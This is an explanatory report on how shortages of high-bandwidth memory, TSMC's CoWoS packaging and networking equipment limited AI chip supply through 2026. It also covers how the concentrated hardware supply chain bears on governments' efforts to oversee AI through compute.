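# How Memory, Packaging and Networking Shortages Shaped AI Chip Supply and Compute Governance

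## What is an AI chip made of, and why would governments oversee AI through it?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The package supplied as one chip contains several pieces of silicon: logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of memory, which hold the data.

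Since 2023, companies have ordered more of these chips than the industry could make. The shortages have been in memory, in the packaging step that joins memory to logic, and in the networking equipment that connects finished chips. A few firms supply each of these. Those firms also interest governments, because a state that wants to know who is building powerful AI may find hardware easier to track than software. Overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the hardware it runs on is called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for it.

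### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia designs the Blackwell Ultra GPU, which it also sells as the B300, but owns no chip factory. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 lists the outside firms that fabricate, package, assemble and test its products.

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, prints circuits onto it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Each wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, so Nvidia makes larger processors by joining two maximum-size dies. The pair holds 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's technical description, and the link between them is fast enough for software to treat them as a single GPU.

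Yield is the share of units started that come out working. For logic dies at advanced factories, it typically runs from 50 to 85 percent and falls as the dies get larger. That range comes from *Methodology*, the documentation for a dataset on AI chip components by the research group Epoch AI. It also puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced logic capacity at roughly 90 percent.

A logic die is of little use if data reaches it slowly. To produce each word of an answer, the chip must read a large part of the model's parameters from memory, and ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board cannot deliver them quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks right beside the logic die. Blackwell Ultra has eight stacks of twelve memory dies each, totaling 288 gigabytes. It can move 8 terabytes a second, enough to read its whole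 memory about 28 times. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, and Nvidia buys from all three.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring. In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is made of silicon. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The industry measures packaging capacity, like factory capacity, in wafers per month, because TSMC builds many packages on one wafer-sized sheet and then separates them.

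TSMC cannot begin packaging until the HBM has arrived, so a missing shipment of memory can leave good logic dies in storage. When a package fails, the logic dies and memory already attached to it go to scrap. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships and begins packaging about eight weeks before.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip of the previous generation. The conversion depends on the kind of arithmetic. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra at 2.5 times the H100's speed in 8-bit calculations and 7.5 times in the 4-bit format preferred for inference on newer chips.

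### From chip to cluster

A single GPU cannot train a large model or serve one to millions of people, so contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the packages into larger machines. One common form is a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Another is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, made up of 36 units that each pair two GPUs with one of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Each GPU can draw up to 1,400 watts, so the GPUs alone in one rack can draw about 100 kilowatts.

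Inside the rack, the GPUs exchange data through dedicated switch chips over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Outside the rack, data travels over a network, usually Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand. A cluster is a set of racks connected by such a network to work on one job. Nvidia describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

A cluster's networking components are its switches, switch chips, cables, optical modules and lasers. An optical module turns electrical signals into light for a fibre cable and back again, and the laser supplies the light. Nvidia, which bought the networking firm Mellanox in 2020, makes much of this equipment itself. Its annual report lists Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Lumentum and Marvell among its networking competitors.

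Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin, again joins two logic dies to 288 gigabytes of memory, but uses a faster generation of memory, HBM4, according to Nvidia's description of the platform. The 72-GPU Rubin rack is now in full production, according to Nvidia's product page.

A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs needs 200,000 working logic dies and 800,000 HBM stacks, which contain 9.6 million memory dies. The cluster fills nearly 1,400 racks.

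### Why supply grows slowly

The supply of AI chips and their parts is inelastic in the short run, meaning that higher prices lead to little extra production. This has several causes, which reinforce one another.

A new chip factory takes years to build, equip and bring up to good yields, and the firms that make the equipment have order backlogs. On TSMC's results call of October 15, 2026, executives said that the company's capacity had historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year and that chipmaking equipment remained in tight supply (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026, in Korean). They expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even though TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Demand has grown faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent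 $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025.

Few firms can step in when an existing supplier falls behind. Sastry and colleagues point out that ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A new competitor to TSMC would need those machines, the skill to run them and customers willing to risk unproven yields.

Even an established supplier cannot start shipping a new part until the customer has qualified it. The customer tests samples for speed, heat and reliability, and sometimes asks the supplier to fix a fault. Epoch AI lists shifting qualification dates for HBM3E, the memory in Blackwell Ultra, among the reasons HBM supply grew unevenly from quarter to quarter.

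AI chip designers can get somewhat more supply by paying more. Advanced logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and other products, so AI chip designers can outbid the makers of those products for existing capacity. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so there are few other buyers to outbid, and more output has to come from new production lines. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for such lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

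Buyers therefore try to secure their place early. Nvidia says in its annual report that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or hand over deposits. A purchase commitment is a binding promise to take components in future quarters. Lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. The market is easing when lead times shorten and the gap between orders and supply narrows, which can happen long before there is a surplus. TSMC had not reached that point in June 2026, when its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply", as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026).

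### How the scarcest part sets output

A chip that needs eight stacks of memory does not work with six, and extra logic dies will not make up the difference. The inputs go together in fixed proportions, so a simple rule gives the number of chips that a set of inputs allows:

chips produced = the smallest of (input available ÷ input needed per chip), taken over all the inputs

The following example uses invented round numbers for one month. Each chip takes two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and each packaging wafer carries ten chips.

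| Input | Available | Needed per chip | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 15,000 | 0.1 | 150,000 |

Output for the month is 100,000 chips. Memory is the binding constraint, the input that limits total output at a given time, so more of any other input would not increase production. 40,000 logic dies are left over, and a third of the packaging capacity has gone unused.

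Now suppose that the memory makers raise their output by half, to 1.2 million stacks. That is enough for 150,000 chips, but there are only enough logic dies for 120,000. Chip output therefore rises by only a fifth, and logic becomes the binding constraint. Even when a supplier expands as planned, chip output may rise by less than its customers hoped.

Chip output depends on design as well as manufacturing. Blackwell Ultra carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, up from 192 in the earlier Blackwell chip, so the same amount of memory supplies a third fewer chips. Yield also affects output. If a logic wafer has room for 30 chips' worth of dies, 80 percent of the dies work and 95 percent of packages survive, the wafer produces about 23 finished chips (30 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 22.8). Epoch AI reverses this calculation to estimate how many wafers a known number of chips required.

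The rule is exact only for one design over a short period. Over several months, a designer can shift production toward chips with less memory, and both designers and suppliers can draw on stocks. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the portion meant for GPUs was HBM. "Available" in the formula therefore means new production plus existing stocks. The rule also applies to clusters, where a finished GPU may have to wait for a switch or an optical module.

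### Why governments look at the hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, begin with the importance of compute to recent AI progress. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and over thirteen years it had grown by a factor of 350 million. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are harder to control than chips because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time.

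They see three uses for this. Governments could gain visibility into AI development, for instance through a registry of AI chips or reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. They could change the allocation of compute, by subsidising access for academic researchers or buying up capacity to influence the pace of development. And they could enforce rules, for example by cutting off compute to a developer that ignored safety requirements.

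Some governments had already begun to oversee AI through computing power. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*).

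The argument that governments can feasibly oversee AI through compute relies on four properties. AI chips are detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of them in big data centres that use a great deal of electricity. They are excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and measure the speed, memory and connections of each type. Their supply chain is concentrated, with one firm or a handful dominating chip design, fabrication and EUV lithography.

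The small number of suppliers that makes oversight seem feasible is also a large part of why AI chips arrive late. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain as highly inelastic, and they observed in early 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. A government could begin counting AI chips at the source with the records of TSMC and the three HBM makers, but chip buyers depend on the same four firms and have almost no alternative suppliers when one of them falls behind.

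## Why could chip packaging not keep up with demand?

At the end of 2023, TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Two years later it had almost five times that capacity, but by mid-2026 customers were again asking for more than it could supply. Orders had kept growing, and the chips had also got bigger. A bigger chip takes up more of a packaging wafer, so the number of chips TSMC could package grew more slowly than its wafer capacity.

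### From interposer to finished package

TSMC makes the interposer first. It builds layers of fine copper wiring on a blank silicon wafer to carry data between the logic dies and the memory. It also etches vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, so that power and signals can pass through the interposer to the substrate below.

Meanwhile, the logic wafer goes through one to four weeks of testing and cutting, according to Epoch AI. Machines then place the dies that passed testing face down on the interposer wafer, beside the HBM stacks. Each die has thousands of microscopic solder bumps on its face, and every bump has to land on a matching pad. Heat melts the solder, which bonds the parts. Resin then fills the gaps under the dies and hardens. The "chip-on-wafer" part of the name refers to these steps.

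Next, TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until it reaches the copper in the vertical holes. It adds larger solder bumps there, cuts the wafer into pieces and mounts each piece on a substrate. The wires on an interposer are too closely spaced for an ordinary circuit board, so the substrate spreads them out. Final tests check that logic, memory and wiring work together at full speed.

Some faults appear only in those final tests. By then the resin has sealed the joints, and it is uneconomical to take the package apart to save the good pieces, so one bad connection can scrap two working logic dies and eight working memory stacks. Those parts cost far more than the packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers spent $38.5 billion on logic and HBM in 2025, compared with $8.3 billion on CoWoS.

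Low packaging yield makes a memory shortage worse because the memory stacks in a failed package are scrapped too. Suppose a designer wants 100,000 working chips with eight memory stacks each. At a packaging yield of 98 percent, TSMC must start about 102,000 packages and scrap about 16,000 stacks. At 90 percent, it must start about 111,000 packages and scrap about 89,000 stacks.

In CoWoS-S, one version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the interposer is a single large piece of silicon. This version is mature, and Epoch AI puts its yield at 95 to 99 percent. But large silicon interposers are hard to make because a lithography machine has to print them in several exposures and line up the wiring where the exposures meet.

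CoWoS-L uses silicon only where the dies need very dense connections. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges at those points in a moulded resin sheet, and coarser copper wiring carries the other connections. The sheet can be larger than a practical silicon interposer, which suited Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips. But silicon, resin and copper expand by different amounts when they heat up, and a large package can bend enough to break its connections. CoWoS-L yields started below those of CoWoS-S, and Blackwell needed a design change before yields recovered in late 2024. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS yields had passed 98 percent by May 2026.

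CoWoS-L also costs more, at about $17,000 a wafer compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S in Epoch AI's model. Spare capacity in one version can't easily be used for chips designed for the other. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

### Larger chips fill more wafers

Epoch AI converts chip numbers into packaging wafers with this formula:

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

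The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends mainly on the size of the interposer. Engineers measure that size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a standard lithography machine can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimetres. On TSMC's results call of October 15, 2026, Wei said the company was producing five-reticle packages in volume and developing nine-reticle and 14-reticle versions, as 张 reported in Chinese in *台积电法说会*.

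The table shows the formula's results for 100,000 chips a month at a packaging yield of 95 percent. The calculation assumes square interposers cut in a straight grid from a 12-inch wafer with a 3-millimetre unusable edge.

| Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 reticles | 24 | 4,400 |
| 5 reticles | 12 | 8,800 |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 21,100 |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 52,600 |

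Doubling the size of the interposer from 2.5 to five reticles doubles the number of wafers needed to package the same number of chips. If TSMC doubled its capacity while interposers doubled in size, customers would get no more chips than before. Beyond five reticles, the number of wafers needed rises faster than the interposer's area, because large squares fit badly on a round wafer. A nine-reticle interposer has 1.8 times the area of a five-reticle one but needs 2.4 times as many wafers.

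Real interposers are often rectangular, so actual counts differ somewhat. Larger packages also usually contain more computing power, so wafers per H100-equivalent rise less than wafers per chip.

### How fast capacity grew

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on year-end estimates from trade publications and analysts: 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. According to TechSpot, TSMC said in October 2024 that it would double capacity in each of those years.

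Estimates for the end of 2026 are much further apart. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES predicted slower growth because it expected weaker orders from Nvidia and a sharp fall in exports to China. A year later, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited a much higher range from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives a figure in the middle of that range.

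| Source | Date of estimate | TSMC wafers per month, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | October 2024 | 140,000–150,000 |
| DIGITIMES | June 2025 | 88,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 | 130,000 |

These figures do not all measure exactly the same thing. TechSpot and TrendForce give theirs for 2026 without naming a month, and Epoch AI's range draws partly on DIGITIMES. The most recent estimates, at roughly 130,000, deserve more weight because equipment makers and customers could by then see the new lines being installed. But reporters may be getting that number from the same few suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. TechSpot's report also included a forecast of about 80,000 for 2025, which turned out to be too high.

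In May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold in all. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk from July that capacity would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Together, these figures imply a capacity of a little over 10,000 wafers a month in 2022, which fits the estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 a month in 2023.

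TSMC's spending figures don't show how much it invests in packaging alone. The company expects to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. An analyst asked for the packaging figure during TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei declined to give it, explaining that the company shifts money to whichever tools are holding up production, which had recently included test machines.

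### Why packaging caught up before memory

The expansion eased the packaging shortage for a while, starting in the second quarter of 2025, just as memory was becoming scarcer. HBM sales roughly doubled that year, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but higher prices may account for some of that growth, and each new chip needed more memory.

Packaging lines are quicker to equip than chip factories. The wires on an interposer are far coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so TSMC can print them with older lithography machines instead of ASML's EUV tools. Much of the other equipment cleans, coats and etches wafers, and TSMC can buy it from smaller Taiwanese firms. TechSpot names two, GPTC and Scientech. In July 2026 Chen put the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. By comparison, the additional 3-nanometre logic factory TSMC announced for Tainan in October 2026 should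 start volume production in the first half of 2028.

TSMC also saved time on construction. In August 2024 it bought a disused factory in Tainan from Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, to convert for packaging. A display-panel factory already has the floor space, power supply and much of the clean-room structure that a packaging line needs.

Outside packaging firms, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, also added capacity. They already assembled and tested chips for many customers, and they could take over some CoWoS steps or sell similar methods of their own. TrendForce reported that such partners would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. HBM buyers have no comparable outside suppliers, because making HBM requires a memory factory and years of experience with stacking.

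This complicates the previous section's idea of counting AI chips from TSMC's records. DIGITIMES expected about 8 percent of high-end cloud AI chips in 2025 to use CoWoS-like packaging from outside firms. One of those firms, SJ Semiconductor in China, had orders from Huawei.

### Did the gap close in 2026?

In June 2025, DIGITIMES thought a packaging shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, but that forecast was wrong. By June 2026, institutional investors quoted by Economic Daily News put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at around 20 percent. According to TrendForce, they expected the gap to narrow to about 10 percent by the end of the year and to narrow further in 2027. If the percentage refers to demand, about a tenth of demand would still be unmet at the end of 2026.

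There was little sign of that improvement in the following months. On the July 16 call, Wei told analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in mid-September.

On October 27, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed supply-chain reports that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent and that equipment lead times had stretched to eight months. TSMC had not confirmed the price increase. Chen had already reported a lead time at least as long in July, so the eight-month figure is weak evidence that waits had recently grown. Even so, TSMC would have little reason to plan such an increase if the shortage were about to end.

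New kinds of customers helped fill the extra capacity. CoWoS orders had spread from GPUs to server processors and custom chips, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which summarised a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times. AI chips also spend longer in testing, so a packaging firm can have room on its assembly line and still deliver late. 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* reported that Taiwan's leading outside packaging companies also had little room left by late October, and that smaller ones such as Greatek were taking their overflow.

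None of these later reports gives a percentage for the gap, so they don't show whether it was 20 percent, 10 percent or something else. They do suggest that the shortage had worsened again after easing in 2025.

### Panels, glass and Intel's bridges

Because large square packages waste so much of a round wafer, packaging firms want to build on rectangular panels. A square panel 500 millimetres on a side has about three and a half times the area of a 12-inch wafer. Under the assumptions in the table above, the panel would hold 49 five-reticle packages, compared with 12 on the wafer, or 16 14-reticle packages, compared with two.

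TSMC calls its panel method CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). It set up a research line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2025 and aims to begin pilot production in mid-2027, according to TrendForce. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to be the first to use the method, with full-scale production between 2028 and 2029. Panels therefore cannot relieve the 2026 shortage. Because panels are large and thin, they also bend more easily than wafers, and the industry has to develop tools that can handle them.

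As packages grow, their substrates must grow too. Most substrates consist of copper layers separated by resin, and they can warp as they heat up. Glass stays flatter and can be made to expand at nearly the same rate as silicon, but it cracks easily. In its *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report*, TechInsights expected both glass substrates and panels to become more common during 2026, while standards for them were still emerging. Asked about glass on the July call, Wei said that most production still used CoWoS and that a cheaper alternative needed about another year to mature.

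Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), which has been in commercial products since 2017, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set directly into the substrate. In 2025 Intel introduced a version called EMIB-T, whose bridges have vertical connections that improve the supply of power to the memory. EMIB-T needs no wafer-sized interposer sheet, so it avoids the poor fit between large packages and round wafers. But the substrate is harder to make, because it must hold the bridges in exactly the right place.

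TSMC has a commercial reason to want Intel to succeed in packaging. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from logic wafers, and customers have less use for additional wafers if they cannot get them packaged. In July Wei welcomed Intel's EMIB-T as a way to relieve some of the demand on TSMC, but by October was also pointing out that no other company had five-reticle packages in volume production. AI chip designers that switch to Intel for packaging can still buy their logic dies from TSMC and will still need HBM from the same three suppliers.

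## Why has high-bandwidth memory stayed short?

HBM is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in every phone and laptop, and is made in the same factories as ordinary DRAM. But a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and almost every generation of AI chips has carried more HBM than the last. In October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026, in Chinese).

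### How a stack is made

An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve memory dies on top of a base die, which exchanges data with the logic die beside the stack. The memory maker builds memory cells on a silicon wafer, as it would for any DRAM, then etches narrow vertical holes into the wafer and fills them with copper. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data and power through the stack. The top die doesn't need them because nothing sits above it.

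Next, the maker attaches the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down the wafer's back until the copper shows. It adds tiny solder bumps to both faces and cuts the wafer into dies. A bonding machine then places each die on the one below. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), the copper connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine has to be accurate to within a few micrometres. Makers test the dies before stacking them and test the finished stack again, because they can't replace a bad layer once it is bonded.

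SK Hynix melts all the solder joints in a stack at once, then fills the gaps with resin in one step. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, with a film between the layers. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method much more productive and better at getting rid of heat.

The bonding machines are also a weak point. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all of its HBM bonders from one South Korean firm, Hanmi. Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025, after SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. The competitor's machines had not yet arrived, and a batch from a third supplier did not work for 12-layer HBM3E. Without servicing, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping within months, or even weeks. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi.

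### Taller stacks fail more often

Each added layer is another bond that can fail. If every bond has the same chance of success, and one failure ruins the stack, then:

stack yield = (yield of one bond) ^ (number of memory dies)

| Memory dies in the stack | Stack yield at 99% per bond | Stack yield at 98% per bond |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 85% | 72% |

If each bond succeeds 98 percent of the time, 15 percent of eight-layer stacks fail, compared with 28 percent of sixteen-layer stacks. Each failed sixteen-layer stack also wastes twice as many memory dies.

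Real yields fall faster than this because small defects add up. A slight tilt that does no harm in the first few layers can put the upper ones too far out of alignment. Makers also had to fit HBM3E into a height of 720 micrometres, so they made the dies thinner, and thin dies bend and break more easily. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, has since raised the limit to 775 micrometres, which leaves room for 16 layers. Raising the limit further would be difficult, because the stack has to match the height of the logic die and 775 micrometres is the thickness of a standard wafer.

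Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more dies on the memory wafer, before stacking. Enough power has to reach the top of the stack through the TSVs, and DRAM tolerates heat poorly. For HBM3E, SK Hynix changed its die layout to include almost six times as many TSVs.

### Three gigabytes for one

One gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, according to Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). He said this three-to-one ratio would rise with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 it was already above three to one, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of remarks by another Micron executive.

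Part of the difference comes from the TSVs, which take up space that could hold memory cells. SK Hynix's HBM3 dies store 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory. HBM3 therefore needs 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data, before yield losses. Lower yields probably explain much of the rest.

At three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Blackwell Ultra use as much capacity as 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

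A memory maker can convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM by adding equipment for TSVs and solder bumps, and the three big makers have done this on a large scale. SK Hynix said on its October 2025 results call that giving priority to HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). AI servers add to the shortage because they also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Some estimates put data centres' share of all the memory chips made in 2026 at 50 to 70 percent, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the think tank CSIS.

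The shortage has also hurt other memory buyers. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48 between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Herbst in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). The research firm IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall 16.7 percent in 2026. DRAM can make up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of phones and laptops, and CSIS lists Dell, Lenovo, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that linked price increases to the shortage. Carmakers have had particular trouble because they take a long time to approve parts from a new supplier.

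High prices for ordinary memory also make HBM harder to get. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) reported in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that analysts in January 2026 expected the three makers' prices to rise that year by 54 to 116 percent for conventional DRAM but only 1 to 22 percent for HBM. The more a maker earns from ordinary memory, the less reason it has to convert another line to HBM. In August 2026, TrendForce predicted in *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E* that tight DRAM supply would limit the wafers available for HBM in 2027, and that HBM prices would rise sharply. AI chip designers compete with phone and PC makers for the same wafers, even though phones and PCs don't use HBM.

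### Why a factory's output may not count

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control about 95 percent of the world's memory supply, according to CSIS. SK Hynix is Nvidia's main HBM supplier. Samsung is the largest memory maker overall but fell behind in HBM. Micron skipped standard HBM3 and went straight to HBM3E, where it concentrated on the through-silicon vias (TSVs) and the power supply.

A chip designer has to qualify each maker's HBM before buying it, so it may not be able to buy from all three makers. Designers have good reason to be strict. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

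Samsung's HBM3E was the most damaging case. Samsung announced a 12-layer version in February 2024, but Nvidia took about a year and a half to approve it. Patel and colleagues judged in August 2025 that Samsung's HBM yields were also the worst of the three HBM makers. They point out that because Samsung had to use more wafers for each working stack, it had fewer left for ordinary memory, which pushed up DRAM prices.

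Suppose three makers can each produce 400,000 stacks a month, and a chip designer has qualified two of them. With eight stacks per chip, the designer can build 100,000 chips a month. Qualifying the third maker would raise that to 150,000 without a new factory, if the designer had enough logic dies and packaging. Until then, the third maker can sell its stacks only to customers that have qualified them.

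The process starts again with each generation of HBM. Micron began shipping HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's Rubin chips, in March 2026, and S&P Global reported that volumes were rising about twice as fast as they had for 12-layer HBM3E. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its sales in the fourth quarter of 2026. The next version, HBM4E, was less certain. In August, TrendForce listed doubts about its qualification and yield among the reasons Nvidia was considering other memory for Rubin Ultra, the GPU planned for the second half of 2027.

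### More memory in every chip

Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, has 288. The B300 has 3.6 times the memory of the H100 but only 2.5 times its speed in 8-bit calculations. Each H100-equivalent of 8-bit computing power therefore takes about 115 gigabytes of HBM in the B300, up from 80 in the H100.

Much of the extra memory goes to inference. While a model writes an answer, the chip keeps in HBM both the model's parameters and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. The cache grows with the length of the conversation or task, so models that reason for many minutes or read long documents need far more memory than early chatbots did. Patel and colleagues observe that whenever chips gain memory, developers soon fill it with larger models and longer texts.

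Operators can move idle parts of the cache to cheaper memory and bring them back when needed. That saves some HBM, but the cheaper memory is usually ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce.

As a result, memory now makes up a larger share of the cost of an AI chip. The four largest US designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, $30 billion more than in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of that increase to HBM. HBM made up roughly 60 percent of their 2025 spending. Its share rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while the share of logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent.

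These estimates come from company filings and analysts' reports. If they overstate the cost of HBM and understate the cost of everything else, HBM's share in late 2025 could have been as low as 54 percent. Micron put the whole HBM market in 2025 at about $35 billion, which is consistent with the roughly $31 billion that Epoch AI's numbers imply for the four designers. Micron expected the market to reach around $100 billion in 2028.

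### Shorter stacks, more chips

By the summer of 2026, Nvidia was looking for ways to use less memory per chip. It had reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more eight-layer HBM4 for Rubin, because of heat and packaging yields as well as the shortage (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Nvidia had originally announced up to a terabyte of HBM4E per GPU for Rubin Ultra. In August it was testing at least three versions, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes, less than the Rubin chips already in production (권, 2026, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, in Korean). It had not settled on a design.

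Shorter stacks are the better choice when memory limits chip output. Suppose there are 12 million 3-gigabyte memory dies, the bond yield is 99 percent and each chip has eight stacks.

| | 12-layer stacks | 8-layer stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Working stacks | 886,000 | 1,384,000 |
| Chips | 111,000 | 173,000 |
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 192 GB |

If a designer put less memory on each chip, the same memory dies would supply 56 percent more chips. But the designer would also need 56 percent more logic dies and packaging, and TSMC was already short of both. Each chip would hold a smaller model or serve fewer users at once.

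SK Hynix's managers explained the change similarly in October, saying that customers wanted to build as many AI chips as possible from a limited amount of memory. They added that HBM4E dies hold more data than HBM4 dies, which would make up for much of the lost capacity.

### When the new factories open

SK Hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how long expansion takes even when a company is in a hurry. The company moved in the first equipment in October 2025, ahead of schedule but after two years of construction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. Nam reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) that the company planned to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, which would be about three years after construction began.

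The table gives the main dates. Micron's come from its December 2025 remarks, and SK Hynix's from October 2026.

| Maker | Site | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First factory at Yongin, South Korea | Start-up in 2027 |
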